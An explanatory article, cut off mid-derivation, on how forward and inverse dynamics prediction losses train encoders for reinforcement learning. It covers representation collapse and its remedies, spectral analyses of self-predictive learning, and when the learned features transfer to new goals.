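# Forward and inverse dynamics models as representation learners for reinforcement learning, and when their features generalise to new goals

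## Agents, encoders and the two prediction tasks

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Many agents work from camera images or game screens, each containing tens of thousands of numbers, most of which have no bearing on the next action. These agents therefore contain an encoder, a network that turns an observation into a shorter vector of features, called the latent state.

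An encoder can learn from reward or from prediction tasks. A forward model predicts what follows from an action, and an inverse model predicts which action was taken between two observations. Because neither task uses reward, the resulting features might be useful for goals not considered during training. Whether they are depends a good deal on what changes between training and use.

### States, actions and reward

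A robot in a corridor of five tiles can move left, move right or stay at each step. A lamp on the wall switches on and off at random, whatever the robot does. The robot earns a reward of 1 when it enters the rightmost tile, which ends the episode, and 0 at every other step.

The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process, which *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) writes as $\langle S, A, P, R, \gamma \rangle$. $S$ is the set of states, here the ten combinations of tile and lamp setting. $A$ is the set of actions, here three. $P(s'|s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier history doesn't help predict the next state. The discount $\gamma$, which is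 at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one.

A policy $\pi(a|s)$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards from step $t$ onwards:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return of an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in $s$ and then follows $\pi$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a policy that always moves right, a robot on the second tile collects rewards of 0, 0 and then 1, so the value is $0.9^2 = 0.81$. If the robot stays for one step first, its return is $0.9^3$, or about 0.73, which is the action value of "stay". The agent tries to find a policy with the highest expected return.

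The robot can't observe the state directly. It receives an image $o_t$, which the encoder $\phi$ turns into a latent state $z_t = \phi(o_t)$, and the policy uses $z_t$ to choose an action. A single image may not contain enough information, since it shows where a ball is but not where it is heading. Agents for Atari video games, a common test bed, therefore often take the last few frames together as input.

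### Why reward is a thin training signal

In the simplest set-up, the whole network is trained from reward. Backpropagating the error in the policy or the value estimate also updates the encoder. A robot wandering at random in the corridor mostly receives zero reward, which provides little information about which parts of the image matter.

In *Loss is its own Reward*, Shelhamer, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2016) investigated how much of an agent's training goes into its features. They took trained Atari agents, discarded the policy and value output layers, kept the other layers, and retrained the whole network. The agents recovered far faster than they had first learned, which suggests that much of the original training time had gone into the features. However, the retained layers came from fully trained agents, so the experiment does not show whether a prediction task would have produced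 equally good features.

Features learned from one reward may also be too narrow for another. Shelhamer and colleagues trained an action predictor on the fixed features of reward-trained agents. Depending on the game, its accuracy was 56% to 81% of that of a network trained end to end on the same task. The agents' features lacked some of the information about what the actions do.

### Two predictions from one transition

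Suppose the camera shows the robot on the second tile with the lamp off. The robot moves right, and the next image shows it on the third tile with the lamp on. Leaving reward aside, this transition consists of an observation, an action and a next observation, written $(o_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$.

The forward model takes the latent state of the first image and the action "right", and predicts the latent state of the second image. (Some forward models predict the image itself.) The inverse model takes the latent states of both images and predicts "right". Lesort, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018), in *State Representation Learning for Control*, give the two in a form that amounts to

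$$\hat z_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t) \qquad \hat a_t = g(z_t, z_{t+1})$$

where the hats mark predictions. A common loss for the forward model is the squared distance $\|\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2$. For an inverse model with a short list of possible actions, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the action actually taken. In both cases the error passes back through the predictor into the encoder, so every transition trains the encoder, rewarded or not. A method can also use both losses at once, as the Intrinsic Curiosity Module of 2017 does.

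The inverse model predicts a recorded action, which the encoder cannot alter, whereas the forward model predicts a latent state that the encoder produced. The encoder can therefore make the forward model's target easier to predict. In the extreme case, called collapse, it maps all observations to the same, or nearly the same, latent state.

The lamp is a distractor, a part of the observation that changes independently of the agent's actions and does not matter to the task. In real recordings, passing traffic or moving shadows can be distractors.

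### Training alongside the policy, or before it

There are two main ways to put these losses to work. An auxiliary loss trains the encoder at the same time as the policy. The total is

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \sum_i \lambda_i L_i$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the reinforcement-learning loss, each $L_i$ is a prediction loss, and each $\lambda_i$ is a loss weight, the number that sets how much that loss counts. Echchahed and Castro point out that no theory guarantees a benefit to the main task, and that somebody has to tune the weights.

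The alternative is reward-free pretraining, in which the encoder learns from stored transitions without reward and a policy later learns on top of it. While the policy learns, the features are either frozen, so the encoder no longer changes, or fine-tuned, so training continues to adjust the encoder using the new reward.

Pretraining makes the encoder depend on the behaviour policy, the rule that chose the actions in the stored data. Shelhamer and colleagues pretrained on 100,000 transitions from a random policy. On the game Pong, pretraining with action prediction failed, while training with the same loss alongside the policy beat learning from reward alone. They attribute this to the data, since transitions keep pace with the improving policy only in joint training. Their results from pretraining on reward, dynamics and action prediction combined are consistent with this explanation. Data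 efficiency, measured by the area under the learning curve, was 2.7 times the baseline over the first 10 million training iterations but only 1.3 times over the full 60 million.

Joint training makes generalisation to new goals harder to study because the first goal's reward also shapes the encoder. If the features later help with a second goal, it is hard to tell which loss was responsible. Pretraining without reward removes this ambiguity, but makes the features depend more on who collected the data and how.

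### Goals, and four tests called generalisation

A goal can be a target state or, more generally, a reward function. In Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a target state $g$ corresponds to a reward of 1 when the agent reaches $g$ and 0 otherwise. "Reach the leftmost tile" is a goal of this kind. "Reach the rightmost tile, and lose 0.1 for every step with the lamp on" is a reward function with no single target state, and the lamp is no longer a distractor because it affects the reward.

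Papers use "generalisation" to mean success after quite different kinds of change. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes these changes with a contextual Markov decision process. A context, such as a level number or a friction coefficient, stays fixed within an episode and can affect the reward, the starting state, the observations and the transitions. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues also review 55 environments and show how often each of the four varies.

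| Test | What changes | In the corridor | Environments with such variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New goal | Reward function or target state | Reach the leftmost tile | 20 |
| New level or layout | Starting states and arrangement | Nine tiles and a side room | 42 |
| New appearance | How states produce observations | Repainted walls, a moved camera | 29 |
| New dynamics | How actions change the state | A slippery floor | 19 |

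The counts add up to more than 55 because 34 of the environments vary in several ways at once. One of these is Procgen, a widely used set of arcade-style games. Agents usually train on 200 levels of a game and are then tested on the full range. New levels change both the layout and the look, so either could be the cause of a poor test score. Other experiments isolate one change, as in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), where gravity or friction may change while the reward function stays the same. Varying only the reward would be the cleanest test of new goals, but none of the 55 environments listed in 2021 did so.

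"Zero-shot" also has two uses. Kirk and colleagues use it to mean running a trained policy in unseen contexts without further training. Echchahed and Castro define zero-shot reinforcement learning as requiring the agent to act well on a reward first revealed at test time, with no further training or planning.

Transfer also depends on which part of the agent is reused, and a single transfer score can hide differences between the parts. If the goal moves to the leftmost tile, a policy that always moves right is useless, but an encoder that records the agent's tile and a forward model that predicts the effect of each move still work as well as before. If the floor becomes slippery instead, the encoder still records the position correctly, but the forward model's predictions are wrong.

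The usual summary number is the generalisation gap, which is the return in the training contexts minus the return in the test contexts. A random policy can have a gap of zero because it does equally badly in both, so Kirk and colleagues recommend the gap as a supplement to test performance.

### How researchers measure an encoder

The test of features that takes the least compute is the probe, a small model trained to predict a known quantity, such as a position, from frozen features. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) built a probing benchmark from 22 games, labelling every frame with the true positions, scores and room numbers from the game's memory. They froze each encoder, trained linear classifiers on its features, and averaged the F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. Guessing the most common value scored 0.14.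 The best encoder trained without labels reached 0.68, and one trained with the labels reached 0.82. An encoder with random weights scored 0.44. A probe score of 0.5 may therefore reflect very little benefit from training, and readers can't tell unless the paper also reports the score of a random encoder.

Average probe scores can also mislead, because they can hide large differences between quantities. In the game Boxing, one of the encoders scored 0.79 on the clock but 0.19 on the player's horizontal position. A high score shows that a simple readout can recover the quantity, but a policy may still not use it. A low score is ambiguous, since the information may be absent or encoded in a form that a linear probe cannot recover.

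*Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2022) examined whether encoders' probe scores predict their control performance on nine Atari games. One probe predicted whether a frame carried a reward, and the other predicted an expert's action. Ranking the encoders by reward-probe score gave much the same order as ranking them by control performance, and the correlation was statistically significant. Action-probe scores correlated less closely with control performance, at 0.57 and 0.39 on two summary measures. A reward probe took ten minutes, while a reinforcement-learning run took 8 to 12 hours.

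The ranking is coarse, though. Two encoders with nearly identical reward-probe scores, 67.4 and 67.7 out of 100, led to average control scores of 0.50 and 0.83, where 1 is human level. The encoder with the lower average had the higher median across games. Zhang and colleagues add that the reward probe cannot rank encoders if rewarded frames look so distinctive that even random features separate them from other frames.

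Frozen-feature control is a more direct test. The encoder stays fixed while a new policy learns from its features, and the score is the policy's return. Raffin, Hill and colleagues (2018) ran this test in *S-RL Toolbox*, a set of robot tasks for comparing encoders, on a mobile robot whose target moved between episodes. Policies given the true positions earned a mean reward of 229.7. Features from a random encoder gave 163.4, more than the 138.5 from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct its input. Here too, trained encoders should be compared with an untrained one. Success shows that the features hold enough information for that task and algorithm, but failure is harder to interpret, because the learning algorithm may be unstable or may never have found the reward.

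Fine-tuning addresses the more practical question of whether the encoder is a good starting point. Training on the new reward can change the features, so a high final score is weak evidence of what they encoded at the start, and learning speed is a better measure. In experiments by Shelhamer and colleagues, pretrained agents mostly reached a final return close to the baseline's, but with less data. Fine-tuning does not always help. Echchahed and Castro report that Yuan and colleagues got better generalisation from frozen image features and worse results after fine-tuning, whereas Majumdar and colleagues got their best results by adapting the encoder to the task.

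The last instrument, planning toward a goal image, needs no new policy. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder and a forward model together on reward-free recordings, then freezes all the weights. At test time the encoder converts the current view and the goal image into latent states, with $z_g$ denoting the goal's. The forward model predicts the final latent state $\hat z_H$ for each action sequence the planner proposes, and the planner searches for the sequence that minimises $\|\hat z_H - z_g\|^2$. The agent carries out the first few actions of that sequence, takes a new observation and plans again.

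Planning succeeds only if the encoder, the forward model and the search work together and the distance between latent states reflects progress toward the goal. When a plan fails, the failure alone does not show which part is at fault. The forward model's errors may have accumulated over a long horizon, or the encoder may have recorded whether the lamp was on. In that case, a robot on the right tile with the lamp off would still be far, in latent space, from a goal picture taken with the lamp on.

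Successful planning is not always evidence for dynamics prediction as a way to train encoders, either. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) describes a planner of the same general design whose encoder, a large image network, was already frozen when the forward model began to learn, so the prediction loss trained only the forward model.

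## Forward models: predicting the next state without collapse

A forward model can predict either the next image or the next latent state. To predict an image it needs a decoder $d$, a network that turns a latent state back into pixels. The loss is then

$$L_{\text{obs}} = \|d(f(z_t, a_t)) - o_{t+1}\|^2$$

A forward model that predicts pixels does not collapse, because its target is the camera image, which the encoder cannot change to make prediction easier. If the encoder gave every observation the same features, the decoder could output only one image for each action, and the error would stay large.

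The weakness of predicting the next image is that it penalises errors in every pixel, whether or not the pixel matters to a task. Suppose the lamp in the corridor usually keeps its setting from one step to the next. Recording the setting then helps predict the next image, and if the lamp lights half the wall, this may reduce the error more than recording the robot's tile does. *Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024) describes the problem in Dreamer, a family of agents that reconstruct images while they learn a forward model. When the background moves, reconstruction pushes the encoder to keep both relevant and irrelevant parts of the image.

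Maes and colleagues tested the effect of a reconstruction loss on Push-T, a task where an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. LeWorldModel, which predicts only latent states, succeeded in 96% of trials. With an added reconstruction loss it succeeded in 86%, although those results varied widely, with a spread of about 7.5 points.

Latent prediction drops the decoder and uses the squared distance between latent states. With the encoder written out, the loss is

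$$L_{\text{lat}} = \|f(\phi(o_t), a_t) - \phi(o_{t+1})\|^2$$

The encoder $\phi$ now appears in both the prediction and the target. If $\phi$ maps every observation to the same vector $c$ and $f$ always outputs $c$, the loss is $\|c - c\|^2 = 0$ on every transition, the lowest possible value. Training can also approach this solution gradually, because halving all the latent states and predictions cuts the loss to a quarter without making the forward model any more accurate.

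### Four remedies

The most common remedy in reinforcement learning is the stop-gradient, written sg, which treats the target as a fixed number during backpropagation. The error then changes the encoder only through the prediction. Many agents also compute the target with a target network $\bar\phi$, a copy of the encoder that follows it slowly:

$$L = \|f(\phi(o_t), a_t) - \mathrm{sg}(\bar\phi(o_{t+1}))\|^2 \qquad \bar\phi \leftarrow \tau\bar\phi + (1-\tau)\phi$$

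With $\tau = 0.99$, each update moves the copy's weights 1% of the way towards the encoder's. With $\tau = 0$, the target is the current encoder behind a stop-gradient.

The best-known example is Self-Predictive Representations (SPR), which Schwarzer and colleagues introduced in 2020. SPR encodes the current observation and runs the forward model several steps ahead using the recorded actions, while the target network encodes the observations that actually followed. SPR then scores each prediction by cosine similarity and adds the result to the reinforcement-learning loss. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, so shrinking the latent states does not improve the score. However, a constant encoder still gets a perfect score, even with a target network, so SPR avoids collapse only if training never reaches that solution.

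Some agents do not use a stop-gradient. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) compares earlier work and identifies two agents, DeepMDP and CRAR, that backpropagate the prediction error through the target as well. Both also learn to predict reward, which is generally impossible with a constant encoder.

Contrastive losses change the question the forward model has to answer. The predicted latent state must match the true next latent state more closely than it matches those of other observations, called negatives. For a similarity score $s$ and $N$ candidates, of which $z^+$ is the true one, a common form is

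$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(\hat z, z^+)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s(\hat z, z_j)}}$$

A constant encoder gives all $N$ candidates the same score, so its loss is $\log N$, the same as random guessing. With 256 candidates that is about 5.5, and any encoder that tells the candidates apart in a predictable way has a lower loss. The encoder can do this using any predictable difference between them, even a slowly changing lamp.

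Variance-covariance penalties act on a whole batch of latent states at once. PLDM, an earlier planner of the same kind as LeWorldModel, uses a variance term that, leaving out a small constant, is

$$L_{\text{var}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \max\left(0,\, 1 - \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z_d)}\right)$$

where $z_d$ is one of the $D$ features. A constant encoder has zero variance in every feature and pays the full penalty of 1. The encoder could still satisfy this term by copying one useful feature $D$ times, so a second term penalises covariance between different features.

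These terms can be hard to balance. PLDM's full loss has seven terms and six weights. Maes and colleagues tried 256 weight settings on Push-T and kept the best, which gave a success rate of 78%. Matching variances and covariances also doesn't rule out redundant features. If $z_1$ is standard normal, then $(z_1^2 - 1)/\sqrt{2}$ has variance 1 and zero covariance with $z_1$, yet it adds no information.

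LeWorldModel closes this loophole by requiring the whole distribution of latent states to match a Gaussian with independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Testing this directly in 192 dimensions would be difficult, so the model's regulariser, SIGReg, projects the batch onto 1,024 random directions and tests separately whether the values along each one follow a standard normal distribution. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, if the projections in every direction are standard normal, the full distribution must be that Gaussian.

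Each one-dimensional test compares the characteristic function of the projected values $h_1, \dots, h_n$, which is the average of $e^{ith_j}$, with that of a standard normal, $e^{-t^2/2}$. A constant encoder projects all observations to a single point, so its characteristic function has magnitude 1 at every $t$, whereas the Gaussian's falls towards zero as $|t|$ grows. The penalty is therefore large however well the forward model predicts. The total loss is $L_{\text{lat}} + \lambda\,\text{SIGReg}$, with no stop-gradient or target network.

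The loss weight $\lambda$ is the only setting that needs much tuning. On Push-T, success stayed above 80% for $\lambda$ between 0.01 and 0.2 and fell sharply at 0.5, where the regulariser dominated the prediction loss.

LeWorldModel did worse than PLDM on Two-Room, where a dot moves between two rooms and its position needs only two numbers. Maes and colleagues suggest that the Gaussian target is the problem, because such simple data cannot easily fill a 192-dimensional Gaussian. However, in their own tests a linear probe recovered the dot's position equally well from both encoders, so the fault may lie in the forward model or the planner. *Sub-JEPA* (2026) applies the regulariser within several fixed random subspaces of the latent space rather than across the whole space.

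*Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) shows that an inverse loss can also prevent collapse, because a constant encoder provides no information about which action the agent took.

### Why a stop-gradient can be enough

The penalties raise the loss of a constant encoder, but with the stop-gradient, such an encoder still has zero prediction error. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) explains why training can nevertheless avoid this solution, using a model simple enough to analyse exactly, with a finite set of states and a fixed policy.

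Each state is a vector $x$ with a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere. The encoder is a matrix $\Phi$ with one row per state and $k$ columns, so the latent state $\Phi^\top x$ is simply the row for $x$. A $k \times k$ matrix $W$ serves as the forward model. It receives no action, so it predicts the average result of following the policy. If $y$ is the state after $x$, the loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|W^\top \Phi^\top x - \mathrm{sg}(\Phi^\top y)\|^2$$

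Two conditions prevent collapse. The encoder's update uses a semi-gradient, which treats the target as a constant, and the forward model learns on a timescale so much faster than the encoder's that $W$ is always the best predictor for the current $\Phi$.

The proof takes only a few lines. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product $\Phi W$, with the target held fixed. Because $W$ is already optimal, $\Phi^\top G = 0$. The semi-gradient moves the encoder at the rate $\dot\Phi = -G W^\top$, and so

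$$\Phi^\top \dot\Phi = -\Phi^\top G W^\top = 0$$

The rate of change of $\Phi^\top\Phi$ is this quantity plus its transpose, so it is also zero. $\Phi^\top\Phi$ holds the lengths of the $k$ features and the angles between them, so training can rotate the features but cannot shrink or merge them. Intuitively, shrinking the features on the prediction side has the same effect as shrinking $W$, and $W$ is already at its best size.

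Simulations on 100 random problems agreed with the proof. Two features that started at right angles began to line up when Tang and colleagues either let the gradient flow through the target or added noise to the optimal $W$. Large learning rates also caused partial collapse, which the proof does not rule out because it assumes infinitely small steps. Real agents meet the two-timescale condition only roughly. Tang and colleagues point out that the forward model is often a much smaller network than the encoder, which helps it adapt quickly as the encoder changes.

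### What the surviving features contain

Avoiding collapse does not guarantee useful features. To find out what the encoder learns, Tang and colleagues examined the transition matrix $T$, whose entry $T_{xy}$ is the probability of moving from state $x$ to state $y$ under the policy. An eigenvector of $T$ is a vector $u$, with one number per state, that satisfies $Tu = \lambda u$, so the expected value of $u$ after one step is $\lambda$ times its current value. A feature with an eigenvalue near 1 persists, while a feature with an eigenvalue of 0 has the same expected next value whatever the current state.

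They proved that, under further assumptions, training never decreases the trace objective

$$F(\Phi) = \mathrm{Tr}\left((\Phi^\top T \Phi)^\top (\Phi^\top T \Phi)\right)$$

If the features are $k$ eigenvectors, $F$ is the sum of their squared eigenvalues, so it is largest when the features span the $k$ eigenvectors whose eigenvalues have the largest absolute values. Latent prediction performs a spectral decomposition of the transition matrix, much as principal component analysis finds the main directions of variation in a dataset.

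The further assumptions are strong. The features must start at right angles to one another with length 1, all states must be equally common in the data, and $T$ must be symmetric, so that moving from $x$ to $y$ is as likely as moving from $y$ to $x$. If episodes in the corridor did not end, a robot choosing its moves uniformly at random would satisfy the symmetry condition, but one that always moves right would not.

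Even with symmetry, training may stop before it reaches the best features. In an example from Tang and colleagues, two states swap with probability 0.9, and a one-feature encoder can get stuck between the two eigenvectors. Without symmetry, the objective still usually rose substantially in simulations, but it hardly moved in one three-state problem. They therefore added a second encoder that predicts backwards in time, which fixed the three-state problem. On DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in a 3D world, adding backward prediction to a large agent made little difference overall, helping on some tasks and hurting on others.

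### Four states in two pairs

A small example shows what an encoder of this kind can lose. There are four states, A1 and A2 in one pair and B1 and B2 in the other. At each step the agent moves to each member of its own pair (including the state it is in) with probability 0.45, and to each member of the other pair with probability 0.05. With the states in the order A1, A2, B1, B2,

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.45 & 0.45 & 0.05 & 0.05 \\ 0.45 & 0.45 & 0.05 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 & 0.45 & 0.45 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 & 0.45 & 0.45 \end{pmatrix}$$

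The vector $(1,1,1,1)$ has eigenvalue 1. The vector $(1,1,-1,-1)$, which identifies the pair, has eigenvalue $0.45 + 0.45 - 0.05 - 0.05 = 0.8$. The other two eigenvalues are 0, and their eigenvectors, such as $(1,-1,1,-1)$, distinguish the members within a pair. Whichever pair the agent is in after one step, it is equally likely to be at either member, so knowing which member of its current pair it occupies does not help predict the next state.

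A two-feature encoder that maximises the trace objective keeps the eigenvectors with eigenvalues 1 and 0.8, which gives the objective a value of $1 + 0.64 = 1.64$. With each eigenvector scaled to length 1, both A states have the latent state $(0.5, 0.5)$ and both B states have $(0.5, -0.5)$. The encoder has not collapsed, but it aliases the two states in each pair. Its first feature is also wasted, because it is the same in every state.

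Suppose the agent has four actions: stay, switch to the other state in its pair, cross to the state with the same number in the other pair, or cross to the state with the different number in that pair. The matrix above describes a behaviour policy that picks these actions with probabilities 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05. Suppose also that the new goal gives a reward of 1 for every step spent at A1, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The best policy stays at A1 and switches at A2, so its return is 10 from A1 and 9 from A2, an average of 9.5.

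A policy that receives only the two features must choose actions the same way in A1 and A2. Always staying earns 10 from A1 and nothing from A2, while always switching puts the policy at the wrong member of the pair every other step. Any mixture averages 5 over the two starting states, and further training cannot improve on this while the encoder is frozen. A planner with the same encoder would also fail, because the goal image of A1 has the same latent state as A2. The two features would be enough if the goal were to be anywhere in pair A.

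### Telling the forward model the action

The forward model in this example averages over actions, whereas those in SPR and most practical agents take the action as an input. *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to this case, with a separate predictor $W_a$ and transition matrix $T_a$ for each action. Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues also assume that the behaviour policy picks all actions equally often, that each $T_a$ is symmetric, and that all the $T_a$ have the same eigenvectors.

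Each eigenvector then has one eigenvalue $\lambda_a$ per action. Policy-averaged prediction ranks eigenvectors by the square of the average eigenvalue, while action-conditional prediction ranks them by the average of the squares. The difference between these is the variance:

$$\mathbb{E}_a[\lambda_a^2] = (\mathbb{E}_a[\lambda_a])^2 + \mathrm{Var}_a(\lambda_a)$$

Action-conditional prediction therefore gives extra weight to features that the actions affect differently. The four-state example shows how much this can matter. Its actions are not equally likely, but the same calculation works if each action is weighted by its probability. Every action either preserves a feature or flips its sign, so every $\lambda_a$ is 1 or −1.

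| Feature | Average eigenvalue | Policy-averaged score | Action-conditional score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number for every state | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pair | 0.8 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Member | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The member is unpredictable when averaged over actions, but a forward model that knows the action can predict it perfectly. Action-conditional prediction therefore scores the member and the pair equally. An encoder with these two features would separate all four states, but the constant scores just as well, so the loss does not favour this encoder over one that uses a feature to encode the constant.

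Khetarpal and colleagues tested the theory on random problems with 10 states, 4 actions and 4 features, averaging over 100 runs. They measured how well a linear function of the learned features could fit the state value, the action value, and the advantage, which is the action value minus the state value.

| Mean squared error | Policy-averaged | Action-conditional |
|---|---|---|
| State value | 6.32 | 6.48 |
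| Action value | 8.31 | 8.01 |
| Advantage | 0.76 | 0.61 |

The two methods had similar errors on state and action values, and each did better in roughly half the runs. The action-conditional features gave a clearer gain on the advantage, which an agent needs to choose between actions. They also changed less when the behaviour policy changed, which is useful when the data come from a policy unrelated to the eventual goal.

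They also tried a loss that ranks features by the variance alone. It fitted the advantage best, with an error of 0.43, but its errors on state and action values were above 10,000 because it discards features that persist under every action.

Khetarpal and colleagues trained neural networks with each loss as an auxiliary loss and averaged the results over 10 runs. Action-conditional prediction did better than policy-averaged prediction on three of four grid-world tasks and two of three classic control tasks, and matched it on the other two. The results support giving the action to the forward model, but they aren't direct evidence about transfer, because the agents learned from reward at the same time and faced no new goals.

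### What reward adds to latent prediction

Ni and colleagues approached forward models through definitions. They call an encoder self-predictive if its latent state and the action are enough to predict two things, the expected reward and the probability distribution of the next latent state. An observation-predictive encoder must instead allow prediction of the expected reward and the distribution of the next observation. (It must also be possible to update the latent state from the previous one, the action and the new observation.)

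They prove that every observation-predictive encoder is also self-predictive, and that every self-predictive encoder retains enough information to represent the optimal action values. Neither converse is true. In the corridor, a self-predictive encoder may leave out the lamp, because the lamp affects neither the reward nor the robot's next tile, whereas an observation-predictive encoder may have to keep it.

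The reward condition is essential to this result, because without it a constant encoder would qualify. Ni and colleagues also show that an agent need not predict reward separately if it learns optimal action values from the same latent states. When the next latent state $z'$ is predictable, the expected reward follows from the action values:

$$R(z,a) = Q(z,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z'}\left[\max_{a'} Q(z',a')\right]$$

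This justifies simple agents that have only a value loss and a latent prediction loss. But the guarantee covers only the reward used in training, so it may not hold for new goals. An encoder trained for "be in pair A" can be perfectly self-predictive without recording which member of the pair the agent is at, and would then fail on "be at A1". Reward-free pretraining lacks even this guarantee and depends entirely on the remedies for collapse.

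The usual squared loss also falls short of the definition in random environments, because the prediction that minimises it is the average next latent state. If a door opens half the time, the forward model predicts a point midway between the latent states for open and closed, which may not correspond to anything the agent sees. Ni and colleagues therefore distinguish predicting the expected latent state from predicting its full distribution, which requires a probabilistic forward model.

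### Latent states or observations?

Observation prediction might be the better choice for goals not yet known if it avoids collapse and retains more information, but Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues (2024) found in *When does Self-Prediction help?* that this depends on whether the encoder also learns from reward.

Voelcker and colleagues compared the two losses in a linear model like that of Tang and colleagues. Latent prediction favours the leading eigenvectors of the transition matrix, even when the matrix is not symmetric, as long as its eigenvalues are real and positive. Observation prediction finds the leading singular vectors, which give the best low-rank approximation of the matrix. The two sets of vectors coincide for symmetric matrices with positive eigenvalues. When they differ, the singular vectors are the best choice if nothing is known about the reward, as Behzadian and colleagues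 had shown earlier. Voelcker and colleagues conclude that observation prediction generally gives better features when it is the only loss, as in reward-free pretraining.

That conclusion assumes that each state's observation is unrelated to every other state's. In real images, some states look alike and some differences take up many more pixels than others. Voelcker and colleagues represent this by multiplying the state vectors by an invertible matrix. Making the lamp brighter is one such change. The features that latent prediction and value learning can settle on remain equivalent to the original ones after this kind of change, but observation prediction can settle on quite different features, which are no longer guaranteed to be the best.

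When the encoder also learns values from reward, they found that latent prediction helps more than observation prediction. This helps explain why latent prediction did better on most benchmarks even though theory favoured observation prediction. They tested their own theory with neural networks on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, to which they added distractors and altered observations. It predicted only some of the differences, and the results in several games did not match it.

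Later results also vary by task. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that a latent prediction loss was crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others. It suggests this is because the loss preserves information when reward provides little. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) combines both kinds of prediction, each with its own loss weight. A small extra network between the shared features and the latent prediction makes the latent loss constrain those features less directly.

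Neither loss automatically filters out distractors. Voelcker and colleagues model a distractor as a second process that runs independently of the task and has no effect on the reward. Each eigenvalue of the combined process is then the product of one eigenvalue from each part, so a lamp is easy to add to the four-state example.

If the lamp switches with probability 0.05 at each step, its own eigenvalues are 1 and 0.9. The largest eigenvalues of the combined process are then 1 for the constant, 0.9 for the lamp and 0.8 for the pair. A two-feature encoder trained by policy-averaged prediction would therefore keep the lamp and lose the pair. Because the combined matrix is symmetric, observation prediction would give the same result if every state had its own unrelated observation. If the lamp instead switches with probability 0.5, its second eigenvalue is 0, and neither loss leads the encoder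 to represent it. Slow distractors therefore do much more harm than flickering ones.

Action-conditional prediction changes this ranking as well. The slow lamp has eigenvalue 0.9 under every action, so it scores 0.81, while the pair and the member both score 1. Their advantage depends on the agent's movements being more predictable than the lamp. If the lamp never changed during an episode, it would also score 1, and if the agent's actions sometimes failed at random, the lamp could again score higher.

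## One-step inverse models: predicting the action taken

A forward model can lower its loss by tracking a slowly changing lamp, because the lamp is part of what it has to predict. An inverse model predicts only the action, so tracking the lamp lowers its loss only if the lamp carries information about what the robot did.

The inverse model is usually a small network that takes the concatenated latent states $z_t$ and $z_{t+1}$ of two consecutive observations as input. After training, the agent can discard the inverse model and keep the encoder.

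If there is a short list of possible actions, the inverse model outputs a probability $q$ for each one, and the cross-entropy loss is

$$L_{\text{inv}} = -\ln q(a_t \mid z_t, z_{t+1})$$

The loss is 0 if the model gives the true action a probability of 1, and $\ln 4 \approx 1.386$ if the probability is 1/4. The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural.

Inverse models for continuous actions, such as motor torques, usually use the squared loss $\|g(z_t, z_{t+1}) - a_t\|^2$. With a constant encoder, the inverse model minimises this loss by outputting the average action, and the loss then equals the variance of the actions.

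Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models*, calculate the cost of a smaller mistake. Suppose actions $a_1$ and $a_2$, taken from the same state with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, lead to different images, but the encoder gives both images the same latent state. The inverse model then gets the same input in both cases, and its squared error, averaged over the $d_a$ action dimensions, is at least

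$$\frac{p(1-p)}{d_a}\|a_1 - a_2\|^2$$

For two equally likely pushes of −1 and +1 on a single motor, this is $0.25 \times 4 = 1$. A latent forward model could have zero error on the same two transitions, because it only has to predict the shared latent state.

The squared loss can also miss differences between pairs of images. If one pair could result from a push of −1 or +1, each equally likely, and another pair only from a push of 0, the average action is 0 for both. An encoder can therefore merge the two pairs without increasing the squared loss, although merging them would increase the cross-entropy loss.

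### What the loss says about information

The entropy $H(A|Z)$ is the average uncertainty about the action $A$ that remains once the current latent state $Z$ is known. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, define inverse information as the further drop in uncertainty that comes from the next latent state $Z'$:

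$$I(A; Z'|Z) = H(A|Z) - H(A|Z,Z')$$

The cross-entropy loss bounds this quantity. If $p$ is the true probability of each action given the two latent states, the average loss splits into two parts:

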